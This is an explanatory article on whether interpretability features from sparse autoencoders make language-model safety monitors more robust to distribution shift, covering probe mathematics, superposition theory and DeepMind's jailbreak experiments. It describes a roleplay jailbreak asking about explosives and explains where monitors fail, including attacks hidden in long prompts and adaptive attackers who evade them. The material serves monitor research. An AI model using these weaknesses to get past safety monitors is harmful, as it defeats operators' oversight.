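# Do interpretability-derived features make safety monitors more robust to distribution shift?

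## What are the three kinds of monitor, and what counts as a shift?

A safety monitor is a program that checks how people use a language model and flags what the operator wants to stop, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, deception by the model itself, and leaked personal data. Companies run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved reliable enough on its own. Developers train a monitor on examples they have collected or written, then use it on other people's messages, which come in new phrasings, languages and formats. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training data and the data the monitor is later used on. A monitor that scores almost perfectly on data like its training data can do much worse after a shift.

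The three kinds of monitor differ in their input. A text classifier uses only the words. An activation probe uses activations, the vectors of numbers a language model computes for each piece of text at each of its layers. A feature probe also starts from activations, but a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, first converts them into a short list of active features, many of which match a concept a person can name. Both kinds of probe are in commercial use. Some researchers expected feature probes to stay more accurate when the data change, because features are closer to concepts. Experiments have found evidence both for and against this.

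### One prompt through three monitors

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examines a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to set aside its safety rules. The prompt asks the model to play a creative writing game as ARIA, an AI from a parallel universe where information has no restrictions. It then asks what ARIA would say about synthesizing energetic materials, which include explosives.

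A text classifier receives only those sentences. It may be a small language model trained on labelled attacks and ordinary prompts, or a large general-purpose model given an instruction before the text. Fomin's prompted classifier is Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, which is told to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and can use up to ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reply has no score, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to rewrite the instruction and test it again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompted model about as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost of each request.

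For an activation probe the raw material is a by-product. When Llama-3.1-8B processes the ARIA prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. Fomin takes one of these vectors, h, from the last layer at the last token of the user's message, by which point the model has processed everything before it. The probe computes

score = w·h + b

which means multiplying each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold, here 0.5. Training consists of finding the w and b that best separate labelled harmful prompts from labelled harmless ones, while the language model itself stays as it was. Since the model computes h anyway in order to answer, the probe adds almost nothing to the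 bill. The operator does need access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model through a company's interface lacks. Such a customer can run a smaller open model alongside and probe that one.

A feature probe inserts a step. Fomin takes h from layer 27, the deepest layer for which a ready-made sparse autoencoder existed, and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix with one row for each of the 131,072 features in the dictionary, b_enc is a vector of constants, and σ sets most of the results to zero, leaving an average of 47 active features per token. A linear classifier then takes z as input, as the other one took h, with one weight per feature. Its output for the ARIA prompt is 0.896, well above the threshold.

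The extra step produces a breakdown that a person can read. The largest contribution, about 15.9, comes from a feature for toxic roleplay with a value of 1.62 and a weight of 9.84. A feature for harmful AI responses adds 13.4, and one for chemicals and explosives adds 3.2. Oddly, the third-largest contribution, 10.8, comes from a feature for non-English or encoded text, although the prompt is in plain English. The ten largest contributions add up to about 59.7, but the output of 0.896 corresponds to a total score of only 2.2, so the remaining features and the constant must subtract more than 57. The total is therefore a small difference between large amounts, and the ten listed contributions show only what raised it.

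### What a sparse autoencoder learns

The dictionary is trained separately, without labels. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted interpretable features from a one-layer model this way, and research groups have since published dictionaries for much larger models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders, with over 30 million features in total, for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) followed with a suite for Gemma 3.

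The formula for z above is the first half of the network, the encoder. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from z:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, one per feature, so the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of a few directions in the amounts that z gives. The basic training objective of both Gemma Scope suites is to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

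The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of active features. With a higher λ, the network uses fewer features per token and reconstructs the vector less exactly. McDougall and colleagues mostly replace the count with a penalty for deviating from a target number of active features. Designs also differ in how σ produces its zeros. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries. The JumpReLU autoencoders in Gemma Scope keep every entry above a cutoff learned separately for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

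In practice the reconstruction misses something. The leftover, r = h − ĥ, is the residual, which Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the reconstruction error. Its importance for monitors follows from a line of algebra. Put ĥ + r in place of h in the activation probe's formula, and write d_i for the direction of feature i:

w·h + b = Σ (w·d_i) z_i + w·r + constant

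The sum is a linear score on features, so a feature probe that uses the whole dictionary could reproduce the score of any linear activation probe, except for w·r. Researchers have tested how much this missing term matters in two ways. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a probe on ĥ instead of h and measured how much worse it performed. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual and added its output to the feature probe's inputs.

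The training objective has nothing to do with harm, so a dictionary reflects whatever text its makers ran through the model. Lieberum and colleagues mostly used text similar to Gemma's original training data. McDougall and colleagues added a round of training on chat conversations for the chat versions of the models. Bricken and colleagues, who wanted to detect questions about bioweapons, added extra biology text. A feature probe thus has two training sets, a large unlabelled one for the dictionary and a much smaller labelled one for the classifier. A prompt in Japanese can therefore be new to the classifier even if the dictionary was trained on plenty of Japanese text.

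A k-sparse probe is a feature probe that uses at most k features from the dictionary. To choose them, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compute each feature's average value over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, and keep the k features whose two averages differ most. They then fit a logistic regression to those features, with k = 16 for probes that are easy to read and k = 128 for accuracy. Smith and colleagues go down to k = 1, where the monitor is a single feature with a cutoff.

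### From tokens to a whole prompt

A prompt of 500 tokens yields 500 activation vectors, and most monitors have to combine them into one verdict. Researchers call this step pooling, and it affects results more than one might expect. The monitor in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is an exception. Instead of giving one verdict per message, it marks the individual words that make up names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to a Japanese company's AI agent.

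Fomin's example uses the simplest method, which reads only the last token. This relies on the model having gathered the relevant information by that point. It seems to do so for harmful intent, since Smith and colleagues got about the same performance from the marker that closes the user's turn as from pooling over the whole prompt. The method works badly for other targets. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found the last-token probe consistently poor, and explain that the stakes of a conversation often depend on every part of it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that last-token probes did worse on unfamiliar data, where two of them scored about 0.69 and three probes that use all the tokens scored 0.74 to 0.77.

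Averaging the scores of all tokens can hide a short attack in a long document. A mean-pooled linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained to detect cyberattack requests missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those buried in very long prompts full of code. Taking the maximum score instead fixes this but makes false alarms more likely, because every extra token is another chance for a stray high score. Attention pooling is a compromise in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. It gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q·h_j) and then averages the scores v·h_j with those weights, learning both q and v in training.

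With features, researchers often take the maximum before applying the classifier. Bricken and colleagues record the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt and fit the classifier to those maxima, which gives it roughly a hundred times as many active features. Maximum pooling does little for raw activations, since a single coordinate of an activation vector has no particular meaning, so a comparison can be unfair even when both probes use the same pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on ordinary test data. Feature probes outperformed activation probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token, on 19.6% when only the feature probes used maximum pooling, and on 8.7% once the activation probes could use attention pooling.

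### What changes in a shift

Test data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. Most of the studies deal with one kind of shift, called covariate shift, in which the prompts change but the right label for any given prompt does not. Even these studies differ considerably in what they change about the prompts.

The shift can be a new style of attack. Smith and colleagues train on four jailbreaks, including a roleplay prompt and a suffix of adversarial text, and test on two others. Fomin changes the entire data source. He collects 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, and tests on each in turn after training on the other 17, so formatting, length and labelling habits can all change at once. Bricken and colleagues change the language or encoding, translating test prompts into Korean, Hebrew and other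 languages and into base64, a scheme that writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Kantamneni and colleagues change the subject in some of their tests, for instance from historical figures to cartoon characters. Goodfire could not train on customers' real personal data, so it trained on messages written by a language model and tested on real ones, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal details.

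The categories overlap. Smith and colleagues' test set has both new jailbreaks and new sources for the underlying prompts, and Goodfire's messages are partly in English and partly in Japanese. The type of shift also doesn't determine how much a monitor's performance drops. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the score of every probe for high-stakes conversations fell by between 0.20 and 0.28 on a new collection of conversations, and the attention probe ended at 0.755. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe, on a model with 70 billion parameters, reached about 0.96 on the same collection. Model size may explain the difference. If it does, a drop measured on a small model is a poor guide to the drop on a large one.

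All of these are fixed shifts. The researcher chooses the new data, and the data do not change in response to the monitor. An adaptive attacker tries a prompt, sees whether it gets through, and rewrites it until it does. Fomin warns that a monitor that holds up on new datasets may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it, citing Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings shaped the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models, concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. The comparisons of feature probes with activation probes deal almost entirely with fixed shifts, so they provide little evidence about how either would perform against an adaptive attacker.

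### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Whether missed prompts or false alarms matter more depends on the monitor's job. Goodfire prioritized recall because any address its monitor missed would be leaked. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on innocent questions about cybersecurity.

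Ordinary traffic gets heavy weight because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them, a false-positive rate of 1% means it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. Then 90 of its 189 flags are correct, or 48%. If a shift raises the false-positive rate to 5% while recall stays the same, false alarms rise to 495 and only 90 of 585 flags are correct, or 15%. Reviewers then have to read about three times as many flags to find the same 90 harmful prompts. The share of correct flags also falls when harmful prompts are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful and the monitor caught 9, only 8% of its flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1%.

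Many of the comparisons report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold, so it can stay high while a monitor with a fixed threshold becomes useless. For example, an activation probe with a threshold of 0 might give harmless prompts scores from −3 to −1 and harmful ones scores from 1 to 3. If a change of format adds the same vector d to every activation, every score moves by w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector. If w·d is 2, the harmless prompts now score between −1 and 1 and the harmful ones between 3 and 5. AUROC is still 1.0 because the order hasn't changed, but if the scores are evenly spread, the monitor now flags half of the harmless prompts.

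Real monitors drift similarly. One of Kramár and colleagues' maximum-based probes, with its threshold set on short prompts, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 7.76% of ordinary long ones. When Fomin tested an activation probe on held-out datasets, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. Keeping the default of 0.5 lowered F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, by 17 percentage points on one dataset and by less than one point on some others. Without labelled examples of new traffic, an operator cannot find the best threshold for it or know which of these cases applies.

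AUROC also includes performance at false-positive rates that few operators would accept. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language-model judge. The probe did substantially better at rates of 20 to 40%. That may be good enough for a first filter before a check that uses more compute, but hardly for a monitor that blocks people on its own.

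What AUROC measures also depends on how a study computes it. Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main results (he merges two of the 18) contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be computed for each of them separately. He therefore pools the scores from all the held-out datasets and ranks them together. This ranks harmless prompts from one source against harmful prompts from another, so drift in scores between sources lowers the pooled AUROC, as does worse ranking within a source. Drift may need only a new threshold for each source, whereas worse ranking within a source needs a better monitor.

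## Why might features generalise better, and why might they not?

A monitor's ranking gets worse after a distribution shift when the monitor relies on patterns that hold only in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested both kinds of probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, distinguish three things a probe can learn: noise, shortcuts and true signal. Noise is a coincidence in the training examples that doesn't recur in new examples, even from the same source. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, recurs in new examples from that source but not in examples from other sources. For instance, if all the harmful training prompts are commands and many of the harmless ones are questions, a question mark predicts harmlessness until someone phrases a harmful request as a question. True signal predicts the label in new examples from the training source and from other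 sources.

More training data from the same source removes noise, because coincidences average out, but it leaves shortcuts intact. Test data from that source don't expose a shortcut either, because the shortcut works there too. In DeepMind's experiment, both kinds of probe classified in-distribution test data almost perfectly, so noise can't explain why they differed after the shift. The difference must come from their inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well.

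### The case for features

DeepMind's team expected feature probes to have the better inductive bias. It assumed that harmful intent is "a fairly simple logical expression" made of a few basic concepts. Some of these, such as danger or violence, would help make a request harmful, while others, such as wording typical of jailbreaks, would only accompany harmful requests. The team also assumed that a good dictionary represents each such concept with one feature or a small cluster. A probe limited to a few features would then have to use those for the concepts that matter most. An activation probe has thousands of weights, so it can rely slightly on anything that helps on the training data, including punctuation, length and formatting.

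Smith and colleagues expected feature probes to have an advantage only on out-of-distribution data. Only the activation probe learns its direction from the labels, so it should fit the training task at least as well. But the feature probes did worse out of distribution, and the team now writes that they are unsure whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe after a shift.

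### Where the argument can fail

Features might not generalise better, because a shortcut can have its own feature. In an early version of DeepMind's data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. A method that picks the features with the largest difference between the two classes will pick the shortcut first if it holds in every training example and the true signal holds in only most of them. An activation probe would probably put weight on both and keep some signal when the shortcut stopped holding, whereas a probe using only the question-mark feature would keep none.

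Limiting the number of features also constrains a probe less than it might seem. A probe with 16 features has only 17 parameters to fit, but there are more than 10^68 ways to choose 16 features from a dictionary of 131,072. Searching that many combinations can select shortcuts as well as concepts.

Harmful intent may also not be a simple function of a few concepts. What counts as harmful depends partly on who wrote the labelling rules, and a dictionary could contain a clean feature for the model's own notion of harm that doesn't match theirs. Smith and colleagues point out that their linear probe generalised very well, which is surprising if the concept is so vague. A possible explanation is that the linear probe adds up small contributions from a great many concepts, which is easy with thousands of weights but impossible with 16 features.

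Or the concepts may be simple and the dictionary may be poor. It might combine several concepts into one feature or lack some of them, so that the probe has to approximate a missing direction with the features it has. Smith and colleagues guess that a mix of these problems is responsible. The remedies differ. Better training could improve a poor dictionary, and a person could delete shortcut features by hand. But if the label depends on hundreds of concepts, a small set of features won't capture it however good the dictionary is.

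### Can a feature probe do anything that a linear probe can't?

Feature values can't contain any information that the activations lack, because the encoder computes them from the activation vector, and the reconstruction leaves part of that vector out. But the encoder isn't linear, so a feature probe can learn rules that a linear activation probe can't. The lost information therefore doesn't necessarily put the feature probe at a disadvantage.

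Suppose an activation is a single number h, and prompts are harmful when h is above 1 or below −1. A linear probe can only flag everything on one side of a cutoff, so it misses one of the two groups or flags everything in between. Now take two features:

z₁ = max(0, h − 1) and z₂ = max(0, −h − 1)

The rule z₁ + z₂ > 0 flags exactly the harmful prompts. It is linear in the features and not linear in h.

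For a probe with one feature, however, the objection is mostly correct. A feature in a JumpReLU autoencoder is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a cutoff, which is the same kind of test a linear probe applies. A one-feature probe is therefore a linear probe whose direction must come from a fixed list. (The match is inexact for a TopK autoencoder, where a feature must also be among the k highest-scoring.) Combining several features produces bent boundaries, and a probe on the whole dictionary can also match any linear probe, apart from the residual term derived earlier. Linear probes and multi-feature probes can therefore each express rules that the other can't, and the remaining question is whether a monitor ever needs a bent boundary.

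### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition gives a reason to think that it might. The term refers to a layer storing more concepts than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, write this as

y = Wz

where y is the activation vector (h in the earlier formulas) and W has one column for each concept, giving its direction. Here z holds the true strengths of the concepts, which a sparse autoencoder's feature values only estimate.

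If there are no more concepts than dimensions, and no column of W is a linear combination of the others, a matrix can undo W. A rule that is linear in z, such as "concept 1 is stronger than 0.5", is then also linear in y. With more concepts than dimensions, no matrix can undo W, because infinitely many z produce the same y. Sparsity can still make z recoverable. If only k concepts are active at a time and the columns of W overlap little enough, only one z with k or fewer active concepts fits a given y. Finding that z takes a nonlinear procedure, so a boundary that is linear in the concepts can be nonlinear in the activations.

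Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that a model stores concepts as directions that add up, which they call linear representation. The other is that a linear probe can read each concept back out, which they call linear accessibility. A probe with weight vector b, applied to y, returns

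b·y = Σ z_j (b·w_j)

where w_j is the direction of concept j. To read out concept 1 exactly, the probe needs b·w₁ = 1 and b·w_j = 0 for every other concept. With two overlapping concepts in two dimensions this is easy. In Garg and colleagues' illustration, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, and the cat probe simply points at a right angle to "happy". With a million concepts in a few thousand dimensions, a probe can't be at a right angle to all the others, and the small leftover responses add up. This is called interference.

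For m concepts with at most k active, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as follows:

nonlinear recovery: k · ln(m/k)

linear recovery: (k² / ln k) · ln(m/k)

The nonlinear formula is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. The linear formula is a lower bound from Garg and colleagues. Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply both formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at a time. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions (100 × 9.2), and linear recovery needs about 20,000 (10,000 / 4.6 × 9.2). A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

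Both figures are rough because they leave out constant factors. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, nonlinear recovery became reliable at about twice the formula's value, which would be about 1,840 dimensions here and would still fit. The linear figure warrants more caution because it describes a worst case, in which one fixed set of probes must estimate all million concepts to within a set error for every possible combination of 100. A monitor usually needs to estimate only one concept, on the inputs people actually send.

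Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, worked out the typical case, in which the directions are random and the probe only has to succeed with high probability. The number of dimensions then grows in proportion to k, not k². For a single concept, the inequality behind that proof puts the chance of interference of size ε or more at no more than

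2 · exp(−dε² / 2k)

With d = 4,096 dimensions, k = 100 active concepts of strength at most 1, and ε = 0.5, this comes to about 1.2%. So a linear probe for one concept could be right nearly all the time, even with a million concepts stored in the layer.

The assumption of random directions is optimistic. Related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which helps a probe when the two occur together. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a harder input, since Christmas appears there without December. A distribution shift can consist of such unusual combinations, and an attacker who searches for inputs that fool a probe is in effect looking for the worst case.

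None of this shows that a sparse autoencoder does better than a linear probe. Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a constant and a nonlinear function to each linear probe barely reduces the number of dimensions needed. A standard encoder does essentially this for each of its features, and Vompa concludes that standard sparse autoencoders have the same limit as linear probes. The autoencoders' cutoffs do allow bent boundaries, but the recovery that succeeds with 920 dimensions needs a different procedure.

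### Solving for each input separately

That procedure is sparse coding. For each activation vector it looks for the strengths z that minimize

½‖y − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This resembles the autoencoder's training loss, except that W stays fixed and ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute strengths, replaces the count of active features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with every strength at zero. Each round computes the part of y still unexplained, adjusts all the strengths to explain more of it, then shrinks them all towards zero, so that the smallest become exactly zero. FISTA typically needs 100 to 300 rounds. The repetition matters when concepts overlap, because later rounds can switch off a concept that an early round switched on by mistake. Once one concept accounts for part of the activation, less of it is left as evidence for its neighbours.

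A sparse autoencoder's encoder does all this in one step, with one matrix and one set of cutoffs for every input. This takes far less compute, but the matrix reflects whichever combinations of concepts were common in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suspected that the encoder would therefore work less well when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations, so they built a test in which only the combinations change.

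One experiment used activations generated from known concepts, with strengths between 0 and 1. The classifier had to predict whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5. The training data included every concept, but concept 1 appeared only alongside concepts from the first half of the list. In the test data, it appeared only alongside concepts from the second half.

When sparse coding used the true dictionary W, a classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to classify them. The true W is unknown in practice, so the team also learned a dictionary with a classical method that alternates between sparse coding and updating the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, this method reached 92% accuracy on the new combinations, against 83% for a linear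 probe. Feature values from sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was the source of the problem, the team kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This hardly helped, as the correlation between recovered and true strengths stayed between roughly 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the classically learned dictionary. The directions in the autoencoders' dictionaries were wrong, and computing the strengths more carefully could not make up for that. TopK autoencoders were an exception when there were few concepts. With 100 concepts, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

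At 5,000 concepts, neither the autoencoders nor the classical method worked well, and both ended with average similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35. The TopK autoencoder switched on the right number of features, about ten per input, but only 3% of them were correct. This is a serious problem for both sparse coding and autoencoders, since a real model may store millions of concepts.

The encoder is also part of the problem. In a small version with three concepts, adding a layer to the encoder made recovery almost perfect on familiar combinations. But the larger encoder still represented every input with the new combination in terms of the combinations from its training data.

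There is less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and a TopK autoencoder 94.6%. This ranking matches the simulations that had few concepts, but the differences are small and the test data were in-distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text, so they couldn't test whether new combinations cause the failures that other researchers have seen.

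Whether a real model has one correct dictionary is also an open question. Smith and colleagues doubt that it has a set of "true concepts" at all, but *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some reason to think it could. Its main theorem, put informally, is that under suitable conditions a dictionary with even one fewer entry would need twice as many active entries to describe some input. If activations meet those conditions, the choice of dictionary is not entirely arbitrary.

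### Three concepts in a plane

A case small enough to work by hand shows how a probe can fail on a new combination. It is a simplified version of an example in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' appendix. The activations have two dimensions, and there are three concepts whose directions have length 1 and lie at 0°, 120° and 240°:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose concept 1 is a request for something harmful, concept 2 is roleplay and concept 3 is computer code. At most two concepts are active at a time, and a prompt is harmful whenever concept 1 is active. The training data contain harmful requests in a roleplay, represented by w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and harmless roleplays that involve code, represented by w₂ + w₃ = (−1, 0). Every active concept has strength 1.

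A maximum-margin probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. With only two points, that is the line halfway between them, at a right angle to the segment that joins them. Up to scale, the probe is

score = y₁ + 0.58 y₂

and it flags a prompt when the score is positive. The harmful training point scores 1 and the harmless one scores −1. Putting the three directions into the formula shows that concept 1 adds 1 to the score for each unit of strength, concept 2 adds nothing and concept 3 subtracts 1:

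score = z₁ − z₃

The probe has learned to associate code with harmlessness, because code appeared only in harmless prompts during training. A harmful request that involves code, w₁ + w₃ = (0.5, −0.87), scores 0, exactly on the boundary. If the code has strength 1.2, the activation is (0.4, −1.04) and the score is −0.2, so the probe classifies the request as harmless.

Sparse coding with the true directions gets this input right, provided strengths can't be negative. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to every strength leaves the activation unchanged, and the candidates are (1 + t, t, 1.2 + t). Since no strength can be negative, t must be at least 0. The smallest total is at t = 0, which gives (1, 0, 1.2), with the harmful request at full strength. If negative strengths were allowed, sparse coding would choose t = −1, because the absolute values of (0, −1, 0.2)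 have a smaller total, and the harmful request would disappear.

However, a monitor still needs a classifier on top of the recovered concepts. A maximum-margin classifier trained on the exact strengths, (1, 1, 0) for harmful and (0, 1, 1) for harmless, learns z₁ − z₃ again, so it makes the same mistake as the activation probe even though its features are perfect. Limiting the classifier to one feature doesn't reliably help. The average strengths of concepts 1 and 3 differ by the same amount between the two classes, so Kantamneni and colleagues' selection rule ties between "contains a harmful request" and "contains no code", both of which fit the training data perfectly.

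More varied training data would break the tie. If we add some harmless roleplays without code, (0, 1, 0), the rule for the classifier on exact strengths changes to z₁ > 0.5, which ignores code. But the activation probe also improves, and its rule becomes y₁ > 0. Since y₁ = z₁ − z₂/2 − z₃/2, the probe now catches the harmful request with code at 1.2 and misses such requests only if the code's strength is 2 or more. In this example, perfect features help only once the data have ruled out the shortcut, and by then the activation probe fails only in extreme cases.

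In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' version, the strengths vary between 0 and 1, the direction of concept 1 is twice as long, and a prompt is harmful when concept 1 exceeds 0.5. A linear probe can separate that training data perfectly. With the same angles, their formula gives the probe 75% accuracy on the new pair, where it raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful prompts. They show that for any three directions that surround the origin in this way, all errors on the new pair are misses.

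### A benchmark with known concepts

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measures how well sparse autoencoders detect known concepts in a larger and more realistic setting. It generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 concepts, about 34 of which are active at a time. Some concepts are subtypes of others, as a golden retriever is a type of dog, and can be active only when the broader concept is. Some also tend to occur together. Each activation is exactly a sum of concept directions plus a constant, so a poor result can't be due to the model storing concepts in some other way.

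They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features and scored each feature as a detector of the concept whose direction it matched best. The best design, Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.97. Training and test data came from the same generator, so these scores don't measure robustness to distribution shift.

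The linear probes did much better than expected from the worst-case formula. They had 768 dimensions, while the formula gives about 2,000 for 34 active concepts out of 16,384. This supports Vompa's argument that typical inputs are far easier than the worst ones, at least when the new data resemble the old.

The autoencoders fall short partly because they have fewer features than there are concepts. An autoencoder this narrow can reduce its reconstruction error by using one feature to represent a mixture of concepts that often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately because they expect autoencoders for real models to be too narrow as well. Such a mixture could hurt a monitor if the concepts stopped occurring together after a distribution shift.

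Matching-pursuit autoencoders use a more elaborate encoder, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. This brings them closer to sparse coding. They reconstructed the activations best of all the designs but were poor at detecting concepts. When the researchers increased the overlap between directions, reconstruction improved further and detection got worse, apparently because the encoder was exploiting chance overlaps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar mismatch between reconstruction and recovery of the true directions on the same benchmark. One JumpReLU autoencoder accounted for 89% of the variance in the activations, but the average similarity between true directions and their closest learned matches was only 0.50. That study ranked the designs differently, with TopK first and Matryoshka last, so which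 design is best seems to depend on the training settings and the measure.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.97 has since closed on this benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a March 2026 post by one of the benchmark's makers, describes how Anthropic's model Claude raised F1 to 0.97 by running experiments on autoencoder designs for a few days. One change was an encoder that corrects its first estimate once, like a single round of sparse coding. With more than three corrections, the features tracked the true concepts less well. Results on real language models have been mixed so far, and the author suspects that some of the gain comes from tuning the design to this one synthetic model.

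## Do features help against jailbreaks the monitor has not seen?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their own argument for using features. They trained an activation probe and feature probes to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with nine billion parameters, and then ran them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The activation probe made almost no mistakes. The feature probes did worse, and partly for that reason the team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

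### DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In this experiment, a prompt counts as harmful if the user wants something harmful, whether or not the model complies. Successful jailbreaks are therefore labeled harmful. This suits a monitor, because the attacks it most needs to catch are the ones the model fails to refuse.

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For the out-of-distribution set, the team used AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, internal chat data, and a benchmark of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

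The team then made both classes harder to recognise. It put harmful requests inside jailbreaks, mostly roleplay of one sort or another, and where it had a weaker and a stronger version of a trick it kept the stronger one for the test. It also made harmless prompts that look harmful, by leaving the dangerous text in place and changing what the user wants done with it. In training, such a prompt might ask how many words the text contains, or list it among innocent instructions and tell the model to skip that item. In the test, it asked for the text in capital letters or for synonyms of its key words. A monitor that merely reacts to dangerous vocabulary would flag all of these. (One could argue about whether the synonyms are really harmless, but both probes faced the same labels.)

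The activation probe, which read layer 20, reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The team also tried probes with up to 50 features from the original dictionary. One-feature probes did much worse than the activation probe and couldn't fit even the training data, but using five or more features mostly closed the gap. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new prompts from the same sources, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

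A bad rule for choosing features could have caused this, so the team tried two. One is the difference-of-averages rule that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The other fits a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, keeps the features whose weights are not zero, and refits without the penalty. The results were similar. But both rules choose features using the same labelled prompts, so both could select the same shortcut.

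The dictionary was another possible cause of the gap. Its makers had trained it on activations from the chat version of Gemma, but the input was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no model replies, so it could easily lack features that matter in chat. Smith and colleagues trained new dictionaries on chat data from scratch and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally. The best single feature after fine-tuning came close to the activation probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Neither mixing the probe's training prompts into the fine-tuning data nor resetting some features so they could learn something new made a measurable difference, though the team suspects its setup was too noisy to reveal small effects.

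### What a probe at the ceiling can show

The activation probe scored 0.999, so even a perfect feature probe could have beaten it by only 0.001. Features did worse, but this experiment could not have shown a meaningful advantage for them. A more useful test for operators would use a shift that makes the activation probe fail, which these jailbreaks did not do.

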